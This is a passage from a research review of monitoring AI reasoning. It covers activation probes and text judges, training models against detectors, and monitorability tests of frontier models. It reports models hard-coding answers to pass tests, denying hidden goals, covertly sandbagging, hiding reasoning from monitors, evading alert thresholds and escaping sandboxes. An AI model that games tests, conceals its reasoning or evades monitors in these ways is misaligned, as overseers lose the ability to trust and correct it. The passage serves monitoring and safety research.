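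The advantage in the second row is small on average, but some cases were harder. In these, a paraphrase changed the answer the model gave without a hint, and therefore the correct label. All the monitors did worse on these examples, but the one trained on original activations did best, often by a larger margin. The exact computation seems to matter more here, since even small changes in wording affected what the model did.

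### The same denial from two models

To show that a probe can detect something beyond the text, researchers need identical text with different correct labels. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides this using models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Two of these models can deny a particular goal in the same words, with one lying and the other telling the truth. A text monitor can't tell the two denials apart unless it has information about the models.

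The researchers fitted probes on FIBS, a set of 163,016 transcripts labelled for false statements. Nearly all the falsehoods contradict something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact, so the labels don't depend on which model is speaking. The probe in the main comparison is a small transformer that reads activations from six layers and many tokens. After a denial, the researchers ask whether the model responded truthfully, fill in "Yes" and then "No" as the reply, and use the difference between the two probe scores.

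The probe had an AUROC of 0.995 on the matched denials with the CoT removed. It caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. This is strong evidence that activations can reveal a lie that the visible text can't.

Results varied more across all eight models with hidden goals. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two trained to hide a gender, and 0.63 for one trained to underperform at mathematics. That last model's AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent itself as having the goal without such an example.

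Another model favoured a fictional cloud company, but only when the system prompt described the user as a business customer. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers and 2% of its denials to free users, with a false alarm rate of 2% in both cases. A probe may therefore miss a hidden goal that is inactive in the current conversation.

A probe wasn't always necessary either. The researchers also compared the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying that it had lied. The median AUROC across the eight models was 0.913 for this comparison and 0.908 for the probe. The model's output probabilities contained about as much evidence as the probe found, even though its written answer was a denial.

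The main limitation for obfuscated reasoning is that the researchers kept only lies that a CoT monitor had flagged. They removed the CoT before applying the probe, but the models had already revealed these lies in their reasoning. A model that has learned to keep the lie out of its CoT might have different activations.

They also tested the probes on false answers that Chinese models gave to politically sensitive questions. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. But a Claude judge had labelled these answers by reading them, so the text contained the evidence. The test is more relevant to a developer whose only available judges share the monitored model's censorship.

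### Why probes can still catch obfuscating models

These findings seem to conflict with *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, whose linear probes still caught most hacks after the models had learned to evade the judge. If linear probes depend so much on text, we might expect their performance to collapse along with the judge's.

But text that gets past a judge can still contain clues. Training against a judge removes what that judge flags, and it may leave or create other patterns. In the coding task of Anwar and colleagues, hacks came to have long, complete-looking descriptions. Unlike a judge without labels, a probe fitted on labelled runs from such a model could learn that this style goes with hard-coded answers. It would then keep catching hacks using only information present in the text.

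Whether a probe can detect more than the text shows may also depend on the kind of behaviour. Hard-coding needs some internal state that produces the constants, though this state may not appear until the model starts writing the program. Sandbagging may not need a separate plan, because training can directly make a model worse at a task. In both *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* and *Telling FIBS*, probes did badly on models trained to underperform.

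The two studies also report different measures. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* emphasises the catch rate. A yes-or-no probe that flagged 90% of hacks and 60% of honest runs would have a high catch rate but an AUROC of only 0.65.

A word-frequency classifier trained on the same CoTs as the probe would help explain the result. If the classifier also kept catching hacks after obfuscation, the judge had missed evidence in the text. If its catch rate fell sharply while the probe's held up, the activations probably contained information that the words didn't.

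### Does a judge know more than its verdict?

Researchers can also put a probe on the judge instead of the model it monitors. Shiromani and Richter did this with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, because the companies behind their main judges don't release activations. Each Qwen model read honest solutions and hacks with innocent narration, and the probe took the model's activations from just before its verdict as input.

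| Detector | AUROC, Qwen3-8B | AUROC, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's stated verdict | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the judge | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Probe fitted on hacks with their original narration | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Probe on a judge that reads only the actions | 0.78 | – |

The first two rows show boosts of 0.37 and 0.29. The smaller model's figures come from the best of eight layers, chosen after the fact, but the probe scored 0.86 even at the worst layer.

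The last row shows that the actions alone don't explain the result. Claude Sonnet had an AUROC of 0.73 when it read only the actions, so the probe added little there. Most of the probe's advantage came from reading the innocent narration together with the actions. The probe may have learned the narration's style, since a single language model wrote all of it. The probe in the third row tests this possibility because it was fitted without any rewritten narration. It still did much better than the verdicts, so style can explain at most part of the advantage.

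The judge's verdict seems to depend on whether the commands touch the grader, rather than on innocent narration persuading it not to report a hack it recognises. Shiromani and Richter tested this by adding a command that deletes the task's tests to each of 20 hacks. Claude Sonnet flagged all 20, whether the narration was innocent or honest. In a set of 25 hacks with innocent narration, it flagged 20 of the 21 whose commands touched the grader and none of the other four.

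Sonnet's verdict therefore follows the actions when they reveal a hack, even if the narration sounds innocent. When they don't, two explanations fit its behaviour. The judge may internally lean towards "hack" but still report an honest solve. Or it may also classify the run as honest internally, while the probe uses labelled examples to find a pattern that the judge doesn't associate with cheating. Shiromani and Richter therefore don't conclude that the judge is concealing knowledge. Their evidence is also indirect, because they tested Sonnet's behaviour but Qwen's activations.

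In *Eliciting hidden knowledge from monitors with NLAs*, Bowkis and Africa (2026) interpret a similar gap as knowledge that the judge has but doesn't state. They had Qwen and Gemma judges read transcripts from three collections, including MALT and Terminal Wrench. They fitted probes and also used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn an activation into a written description that a second model can use to reconstruct the activation.

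Probes did best overall. A word-frequency classifier trained on the NLA descriptions also beat the stated verdict on every dataset except the original Terminal Wrench transcripts, where the agent's commentary was intact. When the judges reasoned before answering, their CoTs often showed that they had noticed the hack. Bowkis and Africa take the probe results and the CoTs as confirmation that the judges had hidden knowledge.

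The probes and description classifiers learned from labelled examples, so they have the same weakness as Shiromani and Richter's probes. Without such training, a very small Qwen model did little better than chance when it read descriptions from evenly spaced points in the transcript, though larger models did better. These descriptions mostly identified the kind of text, such as command-line output, and could be almost the same for a hack and an honest solution. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on some tasks, descriptions of activations added nothing to what a model could get from the original input.

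The judge's CoTs are better evidence, because readers can understand "this is a hack" without a trained classifier. But the judge does more computation as it reasons, so it may have discovered the hack only while reasoning.

The two interpretations lead to different predictions about new kinds of hack. If a judge already recognises them internally, a better question or more time to reason should bring out much of that knowledge without labelled examples. If the probe's advantage comes from its labelled examples, it may fail on hacks unlike them, and the developer will have to collect and label new ones.

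## What does a low score mean after training against the detector?

A developer with a detector that catches hidden hacks may want to add its score to the reward, so that training removes the hacks it finds. Once the score is part of the reward, the detector is no longer held out, and lower scores no longer show that the model has stopped hacking.

### Why the score stops being evidence

The essay *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* explains the problem with a calculation. Suppose only 10% of the models a developer might train are trustworthy, and a test passes 90% of the trustworthy models and 10% of the others. Of 1,000 models, 90 trustworthy ones and 90 untrustworthy ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being trustworthy. A developer who never trains on the test and discards each model that fails gets those odds, and needs to train five or six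 models on average to find one that passes.

Now suppose the developer penalises failure during training, and models can easily learn to pass without becoming trustworthy. All 1,000 models then pass, and the chance that any one of them is trustworthy is back to 10%. The essay presents this 10% as a plausible guess about an extreme case, since a penalty could also make some models more trustworthy.

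Discarding models that fail the test helps only if some of the developer's training methods produce trustworthy models. If 1% of models are trustworthy and those are twice as likely to pass as the rest, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being trustworthy. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many rough measures of good behaviour. Developers therefore have to choose which measures to train on and which to hold back, and that choice determines what they can still measure afterwards.

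### Interrupting the reasoning

A detector would be more useful here if a model could lower its score only by giving up the hack. One candidate measures how much of its reasoning a model needs. Researchers cut the CoT off early, force the model to answer, and check whether the answer already earns the reward. A model that uses a shortcut can often earn the reward almost immediately, while a model solving the problem needs most of its reasoning.

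*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* introduced this method in October 2025 as TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation). It cuts each CoT at several points, forces answers at each, and plots the average reward against the share of the CoT kept. The score is the area under that curve. Suppose the cuts come at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the CoT. An honest run with average rewards of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1 at those points scores 0.325. A run that uses a leaked answer might get 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1, for a score of 0.975. TRACE flags runs that score above the model's average before training, so it needs no labelled hacks, but it assumes that the original model wasn't hacking.

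The researchers trained models on two loopholes each in mathematics and coding. In mathematics, either the prompt gave away the answer disguised as a problem number, or the grader accepted any negative number. In coding, either the prompt contained a solution, or the grader accepted any program with the word "else" in it. TRACE improved on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge by more than 65% in mathematics, and on a 32-billion-parameter one by more than 30% in coding. When the researchers followed models through training with leaked answers, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0 in mathematics, compared with about 0.7 for the judge. In coding it reached 0.6, while the judge stayed below 0.1.

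Other researchers have found that TRACE outperforms a judge by a smaller margin in some settings. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) measured an F1 of about 0.6 for TRACE on both coding and logic problems, compared with 0.1 on coding and 0.4 on logic for a judge. Early in training on mathematics, TRACE reached at most 0.53 and the judge 0.43. The paper's own detector, which compares the weight changes that each CoT would cause if the model trained on it, reached about 0.8 on coding and logic.

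TRACE needs a grader to score the forced answers. *Self-Commitment Latency* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement by comparing them with the model's own final answer. In its experiment, a small Qwen model solved 50 school mathematics problems with and without the answer in the prompt as a hint. The median run settled on its final answer after 3% of the CoT with the hint and 73% without it, and the score separated hinted from unhinted runs with an AUROC of 0.878. On the 40 problems that the model got right both ways, the AUROC was 0.931, so the score wasn't just detecting wrong answers. But the score measures early commitment, which an easy problem can also produce.

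None of these tests involved training a model to lower the score. The TRACE researchers expected such training to produce hacks with low scores, but left the experiment to others.

### Three detectors in the reward

Zhou and Tao (2026) ran a version of that experiment in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on short Python problems, each with one visible test that decides the reward and a few hidden tests. As in the palindrome example, the main hack is to hard-code the answer to the visible test.

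They began with four detectors. One was a linear probe on layer 29, and another was a text judge that was given the problem, the visible test, the reasoning and the program. The other two, the five-cut and single-cut scores, measured early commitment by forcing the model to write its program partway through its reasoning and checking whether that program matched the final one. The five-cut score combined results from 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90% of the way through the reasoning, while the single-cut score used only the 25% point.

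Zhou and Tao first tested the detectors on 256 runs from late in a training run without a monitor. Half of these runs were hacks.

| Detector | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 0.775 | 0.658–0.893 |
| Five-cut score | 0.751 | 0.645–0.868 |
| Single-cut score | 0.732 | 0.628–0.850 |
| Text judge | 0.505 | 0.415–0.589 |

The judge scored nearly everything as suspicious, averaging 0.96 for hacks and 0.95 for the other runs, so they dropped it. They added each of the other three detectors to the reward in three training runs that differed only in their random seed. The seed sets the initial values of the model's added weights and the sampling of its attempts.

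| Detector in the reward | Seed | Outputs that were hacks | Outputs that passed every test | Detector's final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98% | 0% | – |
| Activation probe | 0 | 95% | 1% | near 0 |
| Activation probe | 1 | 97% | 1% | near 0 |
| Activation probe | 2 | 96% | 1% | near 0 |
| Five-cut score | 0 | 16% | 42% | median 0 |
| Five-cut score | 1 | 94% | 1% | median 0 |
| Five-cut score | 2 | 88% | 3% | median 0 |
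| Single-cut score | 0 | 93% | 1% | median 0 |
| Single-cut score | 1 | 13% | 30% | median 0 |
| Single-cut score | 2 | 9% | 34% | median 0 |

All six runs trained on an early-commitment score ended with a median score of zero, but the share of hacks ranged from 9% to 94%. A developer who saw only the median could not have told the runs apart, and the averages would not have helped. For the five-cut score, all three runs averaged between 0.014 and 0.019. For the single-cut score, the run with 93% hacks had the lowest average, 0.020, compared with 0.127 and 0.154 for the other two.

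In the runs dominated by hacks, the model learned to start with generic planning and commit to the hard-coded answer later. This still counts as obfuscated reasoning, even though the detector did not score the text's content.

The way Zhou and Tao turned the score into a penalty made zero easy to reach. The model attempts each problem eight times, and the reward for an attempt is

R = R_task − max(z, 0), where z = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

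The formula penalizes only attempts that commit earlier than the group's average. If seven attempts score 0 and one scores 0.01, that one gets a penalty of about 2.5, the same as if it had scored 1. Training therefore always pushes towards later commitment, however low the scores already are. Zhou and Tao accept that the zeros partly reflect this formula. The formula doesn't determine whether a model that commits late is also honest.

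In the three runs with fewer hacks, 42 to 56% of outputs failed even the visible test, so these runs were not a clear success either. Zhou and Tao read 90 of these failures and found that 88 were real attempts at a general solution. Of the outputs that passed the visible test, 70 to 79% also passed the hidden tests, compared with at most 3% in the runs dominated by hacks.

### A probe that read the wrong token

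In the three probe runs, the model produced almost nothing but hacks, and the probe's score was near zero. The score was about one billionth from the first recorded step, before training could have taught the model much, so it isn't clear evidence that the model learned to evade the probe.

During training, the probe read activations at the wrong position. Zhou and Tao had fitted and validated it at the end of the program, but the software applied it after an added question about truthfulness, as in *The Obfuscation Atlas*. There it gave almost every run the same tiny score, so the penalty was negligible and the model trained much as it would have without a monitor.

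When Zhou and Tao later applied the probe at the correct position, the end of the program, it averaged between 0.58 and 0.68 in the three runs. In the original test, it had averaged 0.80 on hacks and 0.46 on the other runs. The scores at the correct position would have given a developer some reason for concern.

Testing the probe on labelled runs, exactly as the training software would use it, should have exposed the fault. The spread of the probe's scores matters as well as their accuracy. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which trains models to write practice problems, found that a probe can classify held-out examples well and still provide almost no training signal, because it gives nearly the same score to everything the current model produces.

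Keeping a detector out of the reward removes the direct pressure on its score, but it doesn't make a weak detector reliable. In the six early-commitment runs, the same probe was a held-out monitor. Three of these runs were dominated by hacks. Applied at the end of the program, the probe averaged 0.78 and 0.70 in two of them but only 0.25 in the third, which was lower than its 0.54 in a run with 16% hacks. Most hacks in the third run were not the simple hard-coding that dominated the data used to fit the probe, which may be why it missed them.

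### What three seeds can't show

Zhou and Tao's main claim is that the median can't show that a model is under control. One run with few hacks and one with many are enough to support this, since the same settings produced a median of zero in both cases.

Three runs per detector are too few to say how often each outcome occurs. With the single-cut score, hacks dominated one run in three, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 79%. There are also too few runs to rank the two early-commitment scores. Even if all three runs with one score had turned to hacking and none with the other had, a split that extreme would arise by chance one time in ten.

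It is also unclear whether the early-commitment penalties reduced hacking at all. Only one run had no monitor, though the faulty probe left three more close to unmonitored. All four turned to hacking, compared with three of the six early-commitment runs. Even if the penalties had no effect, the three runs that did not turn to hacking would all be early-commitment runs about one time in six.

The runs with fewer hacks might have hacked more if training had continued past step 120, since one of the other runs turned to hacking only at step 96. Zhou and Tao also discarded and repeated a single-cut run that had stopped passing any visible tests. Every run used the same problems and only a weak penalty for drifting from the original model. Earlier research had found hacking and probe evasion to be common in that setting.

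### Filtering with a frozen copy

Zhou and Tao, like Wong and colleagues, report in their review of earlier work that models trained against probes can learn to evade them. Part of the risk is that training changes the model whose activations the probe reads. To avoid this, a frozen copy of the original model can process the text that the trained model wrote, and the probe can read the copy's activations instead. The trained model can then lower its score only by writing different text.

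Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, used a frozen copy to train models not to pad, meaning to keep reasoning after they could already give the right answer. They found that point by making the model answer after each step, as TRACE does, then labelled every later step as padding and fitted a probe on these labels. During training, any run whose average probe score exceeded a threshold earned no reward and had no direct influence on the update.

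| Task | Flagged as padded, ordinary training | Flagged as padded, filtered training | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.6% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 83.0% |
| Competitive programming | 26.7% | 7.6% | 21.4% | 18.3% |
| Tool use | 52.7% | 46.8% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| General knowledge | 1.6% | 0.8% | 62.4% | 62.4% |

Parekh and Goyal describe these as reductions of 11 to 100%, but the 100% is a fall from three flagged runs to none among 500. The clearest result is in programming, where flagged runs fell from 35 to 10 among 131. The programming accuracy is from the end of training. The best accuracy during training was higher with the filter (37%) than without it (30%).

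The same probe filtered the runs and measured the padding, so these figures have the same weakness as Zhou and Tao's zeros. Parekh and Goyal therefore added independent checks. A GPT-4.1 judge that never saw the probe's scores rated 73% of the filtered model's programming runs as free of padding, compared with 49% after ordinary training. A second judge, shown pairs of runs without knowing which model wrote them, found more padding in the ordinary model's run in 57 to 72% of pairs, depending on the task. They also forced answers again to produce new labels for the programming runs, and the original probe separated the two classes perfectly, which is surprisingly good given that its AUROC was 0.928 when they first fitted it.

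This is much better evidence than a low probe score, although it comes from one training run per setting. But padding is easier to remove than a hack, because a model loses no task reward by stopping once it has the answer and may lose a lot by giving up a hack. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the same filter would stop a hack that raises reward. A frozen copy also receives only the text, so a hack with convincing text may get past it just as it gets past a judge.

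Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tested a frozen copy on harmful answers, which are closer to behaviour developers worry about. At the same level of usefulness, rewards from the frozen copy left the model less harmful than rewards from probes that were kept updated, and also easier to monitor. The researchers found that an original probe stays largely reliable if training uses its score only as a reward. When training could also adjust the activations directly to lower the score, the original probe became much worse at detecting reward hacks, even though hacking had declined. A newly fitted linear probe worked again.

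Ordinary training can also weaken a probe, so a failing probe doesn't prove that a model is hiding something. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), training on a coding reward lowered the performance of a probe fitted on the original model from 0.864 to 0.714. The performance of a probe refitted at each stage fell only to 0.792.

Wong and colleagues observed something similar when they gave the same text to the trained model and the original one and compared the probe's scores. With a probe fitted on data from outside the task, the score was 0.24 lower on the trained model, and most runs ended in hacking. With a probe fitted on hacks from the task itself, the score was 0.32 lower on new seeds, but hacking was suppressed. The size of the drop therefore didn't show which models were hacking. When they removed flagged runs from training instead of penalising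 them, the score difference disappeared, but some models still learned to hack.

### Checking what the model does

In Zhou and Tao's study, only the hidden tests showed which models were mostly hacking. They argue that any detector used in training needs a similar independent check of behaviour. The check must test whether the work is sound, and its result must not be used in the reward.

Such a check can take little work because it doesn't have to cover every output. Zhou and Tao ran the hidden tests on 128 outputs from each finished model. The closest pair of models from the two groups had 20 and 113 hacks. The 95% intervals for their hack rates are about 10 to 23% and 82 to 93%, so a smaller sample would also have separated them.

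Wong and colleagues tested the model with the loophole closed. This works even when a hack is hard to recognise, because a model that relied on the loophole does badly without it. In their biography task, the probe caught 68% of hacks in the data used to fit it but only about 30% of those that emerged during training, so checking the probe before training isn't enough.

Developers also have to limit how they use the check, because repeatedly changing the training settings until a model passes selects for models that pass. This selection weakens the evidence, though the essay on misalignment detectors argues that it does so much more slowly than training on the check. Testing the final model on a fresh set of hidden tests would avoid the problem.

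Hidden tests can also miss hacks. Zhou and Tao used only two per problem, so a program that hard-coded enough cases could pass both. They also reviewed the passing programs less closely than the hacks in the original run, so the true share of hacks in the three better runs could be higher than 9 to 16%.

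## How well do these methods work on current frontier models?

Most of the models in the experiments so far were small, and researchers often trained them until they could get past a detector. Frontier developers try to avoid such training. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* repeats the company's commitment not to put direct training pressure on the CoTs of its frontier models. OpenAI has since broken that commitment by accident, and its own investigation found no clear harm. Redwood Research's reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. Tests on frontier models therefore mostly measure how much the reasoning reveals when the model hasn't been deliberately trained to hide anything, or how well the model hides something when told to.

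Outside researchers also have less access to models' reasoning than developers do, and most of the available figures come from the company that built the model. Apollo Research, which tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, had no access to the CoT of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5. UK AISI relied on summaries of Astra's reasoning in some tests, and up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* recommends that developers give third parties access to CoTs and publish four indicators of how natural and faithful the reasoning is and how well monitoring works. Its audit found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each left out at least one of the four indicators.

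### The baseline from December 2025

The first results from OpenAI's evaluation suite, published in December 2025, were fairly reassuring. In almost every setting, monitors that read the CoT did much better than monitors that read only actions and final answers. Most frontier reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, with some exceptions. Scores were very low on Scruples, a task that tests whether a model's reasoning reveals sycophancy.

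Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. A developer can often reach the same level of capability with either a large model that reasons briefly or a smaller one that reasons at length. OpenAI compared these options by training a family of models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute. At equal capability, the smaller model with more reasoning was easier to monitor but used more compute to answer. OpenAI calls this extra compute a "monitorability tax". It trained each model only once, and one of them was well off the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

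OpenAI also tracked monitorability through two frontier reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI warned that these were only two runs and that much larger ones could turn out differently.

### Control over the reasoning

In March 2026, OpenAI published CoT-Control, a test suite that measures CoT controllability, which is a model's ability to shape its own reasoning on request. A model would need this ability to hide its reasoning. If it can't keep a given word out of its CoT when asked, it probably can't keep a plan out either. Each test pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the CoT, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain keywords. The score is the share of CoTs that comply.

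All 13 models tested scored low on CoT controllability, the lowest at 0.1%. Many wrote in their CoT that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell when models reasoned for longer. It also fell with reinforcement learning, by more than a factor of ten in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model trained on mathematics. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk at the time and said it would report it for future models.

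Six months later the picture had changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the share of CoTs that followed the instruction, among those of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

| Model | CoTs that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The comparison holds chain-of-thought (CoT) length roughly constant because short CoTs are easier for a model to control and Astra's are shorter. Astra could alternate upper and lower case through a whole calculation, or fill its CoT with unrelated imagery and still answer the question correctly.

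Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, whereas the Olmo model's decreased. OpenAI is fairly confident that significant direct grading of the CoT didn't cause the increase, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture didn't either. It was still looking for the cause when it released Astra.

OpenAI's November 2026 study of the model lifecycle found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase controllability. The March result on reinforcement learning therefore doesn't hold in general. It came from one small model trained on one subject, which may be why it was a poor guide to Astra. The November study also found that some architectural changes, like stronger base models, improve reasoning without a CoT.

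### What Astra's reasoning reveals by default

Controllability shows what a model can do on request. OpenAI also ran its evaluation suite on Astra without asking it to hide anything, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. It compared Astra's average g-mean² with Sol's:

| What the monitor read | Astra compared with Sol |
|---|---|
| CoT only | Lower at most CoT lengths, with a smaller gap for long CoTs |
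| Actions and final answers only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most output lengths |

Most of the drop in the first row comes from shorter CoTs, some of them empty or nearly so. In three environments, including the coding tasks that no legitimate program can pass, the gap largely closes when both models write long CoTs of the same length. The gap remains in two others, one of which tests whether a patient's stated opinion changes the model's answer to a health question. The opinion shifts Astra's answers, but its CoT gives a rationale that looks independent of the opinion.

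The comparison at equal length helps explain the drop, but it understates the problem for a developer, because users choose a reasoning effort (a setting for how much the model reasons) rather than the length of a particular CoT. At medium effort, Astra scored lower than Sol in almost every environment.

The closest thing to obfuscated reasoning appears in the impossible coding tasks. When the CoTs were short, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol was more likely to say that it was bypassing the constraint. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to where the monitor drew the line between suspicious and innocent, and says the wording isn't necessarily deliberate. Such wording can mislead a monitor whether or not it is deliberate. Shiromani and Richter used the same kind of excuse in the innocent narration they wrote for their hacks.

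Astra's higher action-only score is only partly a real improvement. In two environments, its final answers more often mention the hint that influenced them. But in an agentic sabotage test, Astra scored better than Sol because it was worse at hiding the data it leaked, and in the impossible coding tasks, the difference came from false alarms on Sol's runs. A developer who saw only the average might conclude that Astra had become more open in its actions.

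### When the model is told to misbehave

In a second set of tests, OpenAI instructed the models to do something harmful and usually to hide it. The monitors didn't see these instructions. The results for Astra depended heavily on what the monitors could read.

| Test | Monitor that read only the CoT | Monitor that read everything |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a decoy server, no mention of a monitor | Caught every attack | Caught every attack |
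| Same attack, model told that a monitor reads its CoT | Caught substantially fewer | Caught every attack |
| Sabotage of simulated OpenAI services | Missed Astra much more often than Sol | Missed almost none |
| Escape from a sandbox | Missed some, especially at low reasoning effort | Missed none |
| Deliberately wrong answers, model told to avoid detection | Caught under 11% | Caught almost none |

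The second row shows results when OpenAI told Astra about the monitor but didn't ask it to evade it. Astra still wrote much shorter CoTs, and some successful attacks had none. But its actions revealed the attack, so the monitor with full access performed no worse. Sol didn't show this kind of evasion.

The near-zero miss rate for sabotage comes from a monitor that OpenAI built to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms. The monitoring system it actually uses ranks alerts by urgency and pages the security team only for the highest rank, which Astra sometimes avoided. Lower-ranked alerts are read later, which is little better than a miss for a developer who needs to stop an agent mid-task.

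The last row is different because a wrong answer isn't in itself evidence of sandbagging. OpenAI told the models to underperform on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, which lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then looked at the questions that a model had answered correctly without that instruction and wrongly with it. A monitor designed to look for sandbagging caught nearly all of these cases from Sol's CoT, even when Sol had instructions to avoid detection. It caught fewer than 11% of Astra's cases, and none on an internal software-engineering benchmark. The catch rate hardly changed when OpenAI only mentioned that a monitor was reading the CoT.

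The figure for the monitor with full access comes from the first layer of OpenAI's production system. That layer caught almost none of either model's sandbagging on these questions, even when the models had no instructions to hide it. The specialised monitor found plenty of evidence in Sol's CoT, so the production monitor probably wasn't set up to detect sandbagging. Better instructions might fix that for Sol, but they would help much less with a model whose CoT no longer contains the evidence. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

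OpenAI also tested whether Astra could hide reasoning that it needed. It gave the models a coding task and a secret mathematics problem that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra solved these problems, but a monitor with full access detected it every time. This result agrees with earlier evidence from Emmons and colleagues. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks a model can do without a CoT.

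That inference is a little too optimistic. The monitor was set up to look for irrelevant mathematics, which stands out in a coding task. A model that needs its CoT for a harmful task may still be able to leave out the step that reveals the harm. Astra can also do many more tasks without a CoT than earlier models could.

A model could manipulate the evaluation suite. On the impossible coding tasks, the monitor caught fewer of Astra's hacks when OpenAI asked the model to be less monitorable than when OpenAI asked it to be more monitorable. The catch rate for Sol was about the same in both cases. Astra couldn't make itself easier to monitor than usual, so it probably couldn't inflate its score directly, but a model could still behave normally in tests and hide more in use. Apollo Research found that, at a high reasoning effort, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with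 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo didn't consider low rates of misbehaviour in its tests to be substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

In nearly all of these results, the model was following instructions to misbehave. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra is more likely than Sol to respect security restrictions without such instructions, and the company gives this as its reason for releasing Astra. It now runs a monitor with access to CoTs and actions on all tool-using traffic, inside and outside the company. It is also investigating activation monitoring and ways of training models to be more monitorable, and it names confessions, in which a model reports on its own conduct, as another option. OpenAI says it won't let monitoring decline beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations.

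### UK AISI's measurements across developers

UK AISI tests models from several companies before release, so it can tell whether Astra is an isolated case. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected when it published *Loss of Oversight* in May.

One of these properties is how much a model needs to write down. The institute gives models competition mathematics problems to solve without written working and finds the difficulty at which they solve half, measured by the time a strong student would need. In the Astra card, the figure is 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for Sol. In the December report, according to 凤凰网科技, it is about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 for the models tested before it. Astra's figure is therefore roughly seven to nine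 times higher in these comparisons. The institute warned in September that the estimate might be too high if Astra had already seen some of the problems in training.

UK AISI also tested controllability, and Astra followed the instruction in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. These figures are higher than OpenAI's, and the two tests may have used different instructions and lengths, but both show a large rise. Recent models from other developers are also better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The December report has no data on how often models do this in ordinary use.

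The institute could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, though it was more compressed than Sol's and contained more phrases with no clear meaning. Some of these phrases would probably make sense with more context. There is preliminary evidence that the reasoning becomes harder to read in the later turns of a long task.

The sandbox experiment with an action-only monitor is the clearest test of an actual monitor. The newest model in the report, identified only by the code name DERWENT, escaped the weakest sandbox without an alert in 32% of its attempts, less often than Claude Mythos 5.2 (45%) but more often than earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused in most of its runs, so it escaped without an alert in about 16% of all the runs in which it was asked to. The 45% figure is the better guide to what it could do if it decided to escape.

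### Proxies and measured detection

UK AISI didn't test whether Astra can evade monitors in practice, and it makes no claim about the model's overall monitorability. Its mathematics and controllability scores are proxies that measure abilities that would help a model evade a monitor, unlike a catch rate, which measures how a monitor performed on real runs.

A developer can't predict a monitor's catch rate from a model's controllability score alone, because the catch rate also depends on what the monitor reads and what it has been told to look for. In the Astra card, Astra's controllability score was nearly four times Sol's, yet a monitor with full access still caught every attack on the decoy server. OpenAI's production monitor missed nearly all of Sol's sandbagging, even though Sol's controllability was low.

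Proxies are still useful as early warnings. Researchers can measure a catch rate only when a model misbehaves, and OpenAI expects tests to produce less misbehaviour as models become better aligned. They can measure controllability on any model, including one that never misbehaves in a test. Astra's jump in controllability is a good reason to run the more demanding tests with real monitors, which did find a serious problem in the sandbagging case.

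### Probes in production

Activation probes would avoid some of these difficulties, since a model can shorten its CoT without changing what its activations contain. Google DeepMind already runs probes in public versions of Gemini, but the probes that Kramár and colleagues describe read activations from the user's prompt to flag requests for help with cyberattacks, rather than detect obfuscated reasoning. The researchers did not study probes on the model's own output, which they call an important direction for future work.

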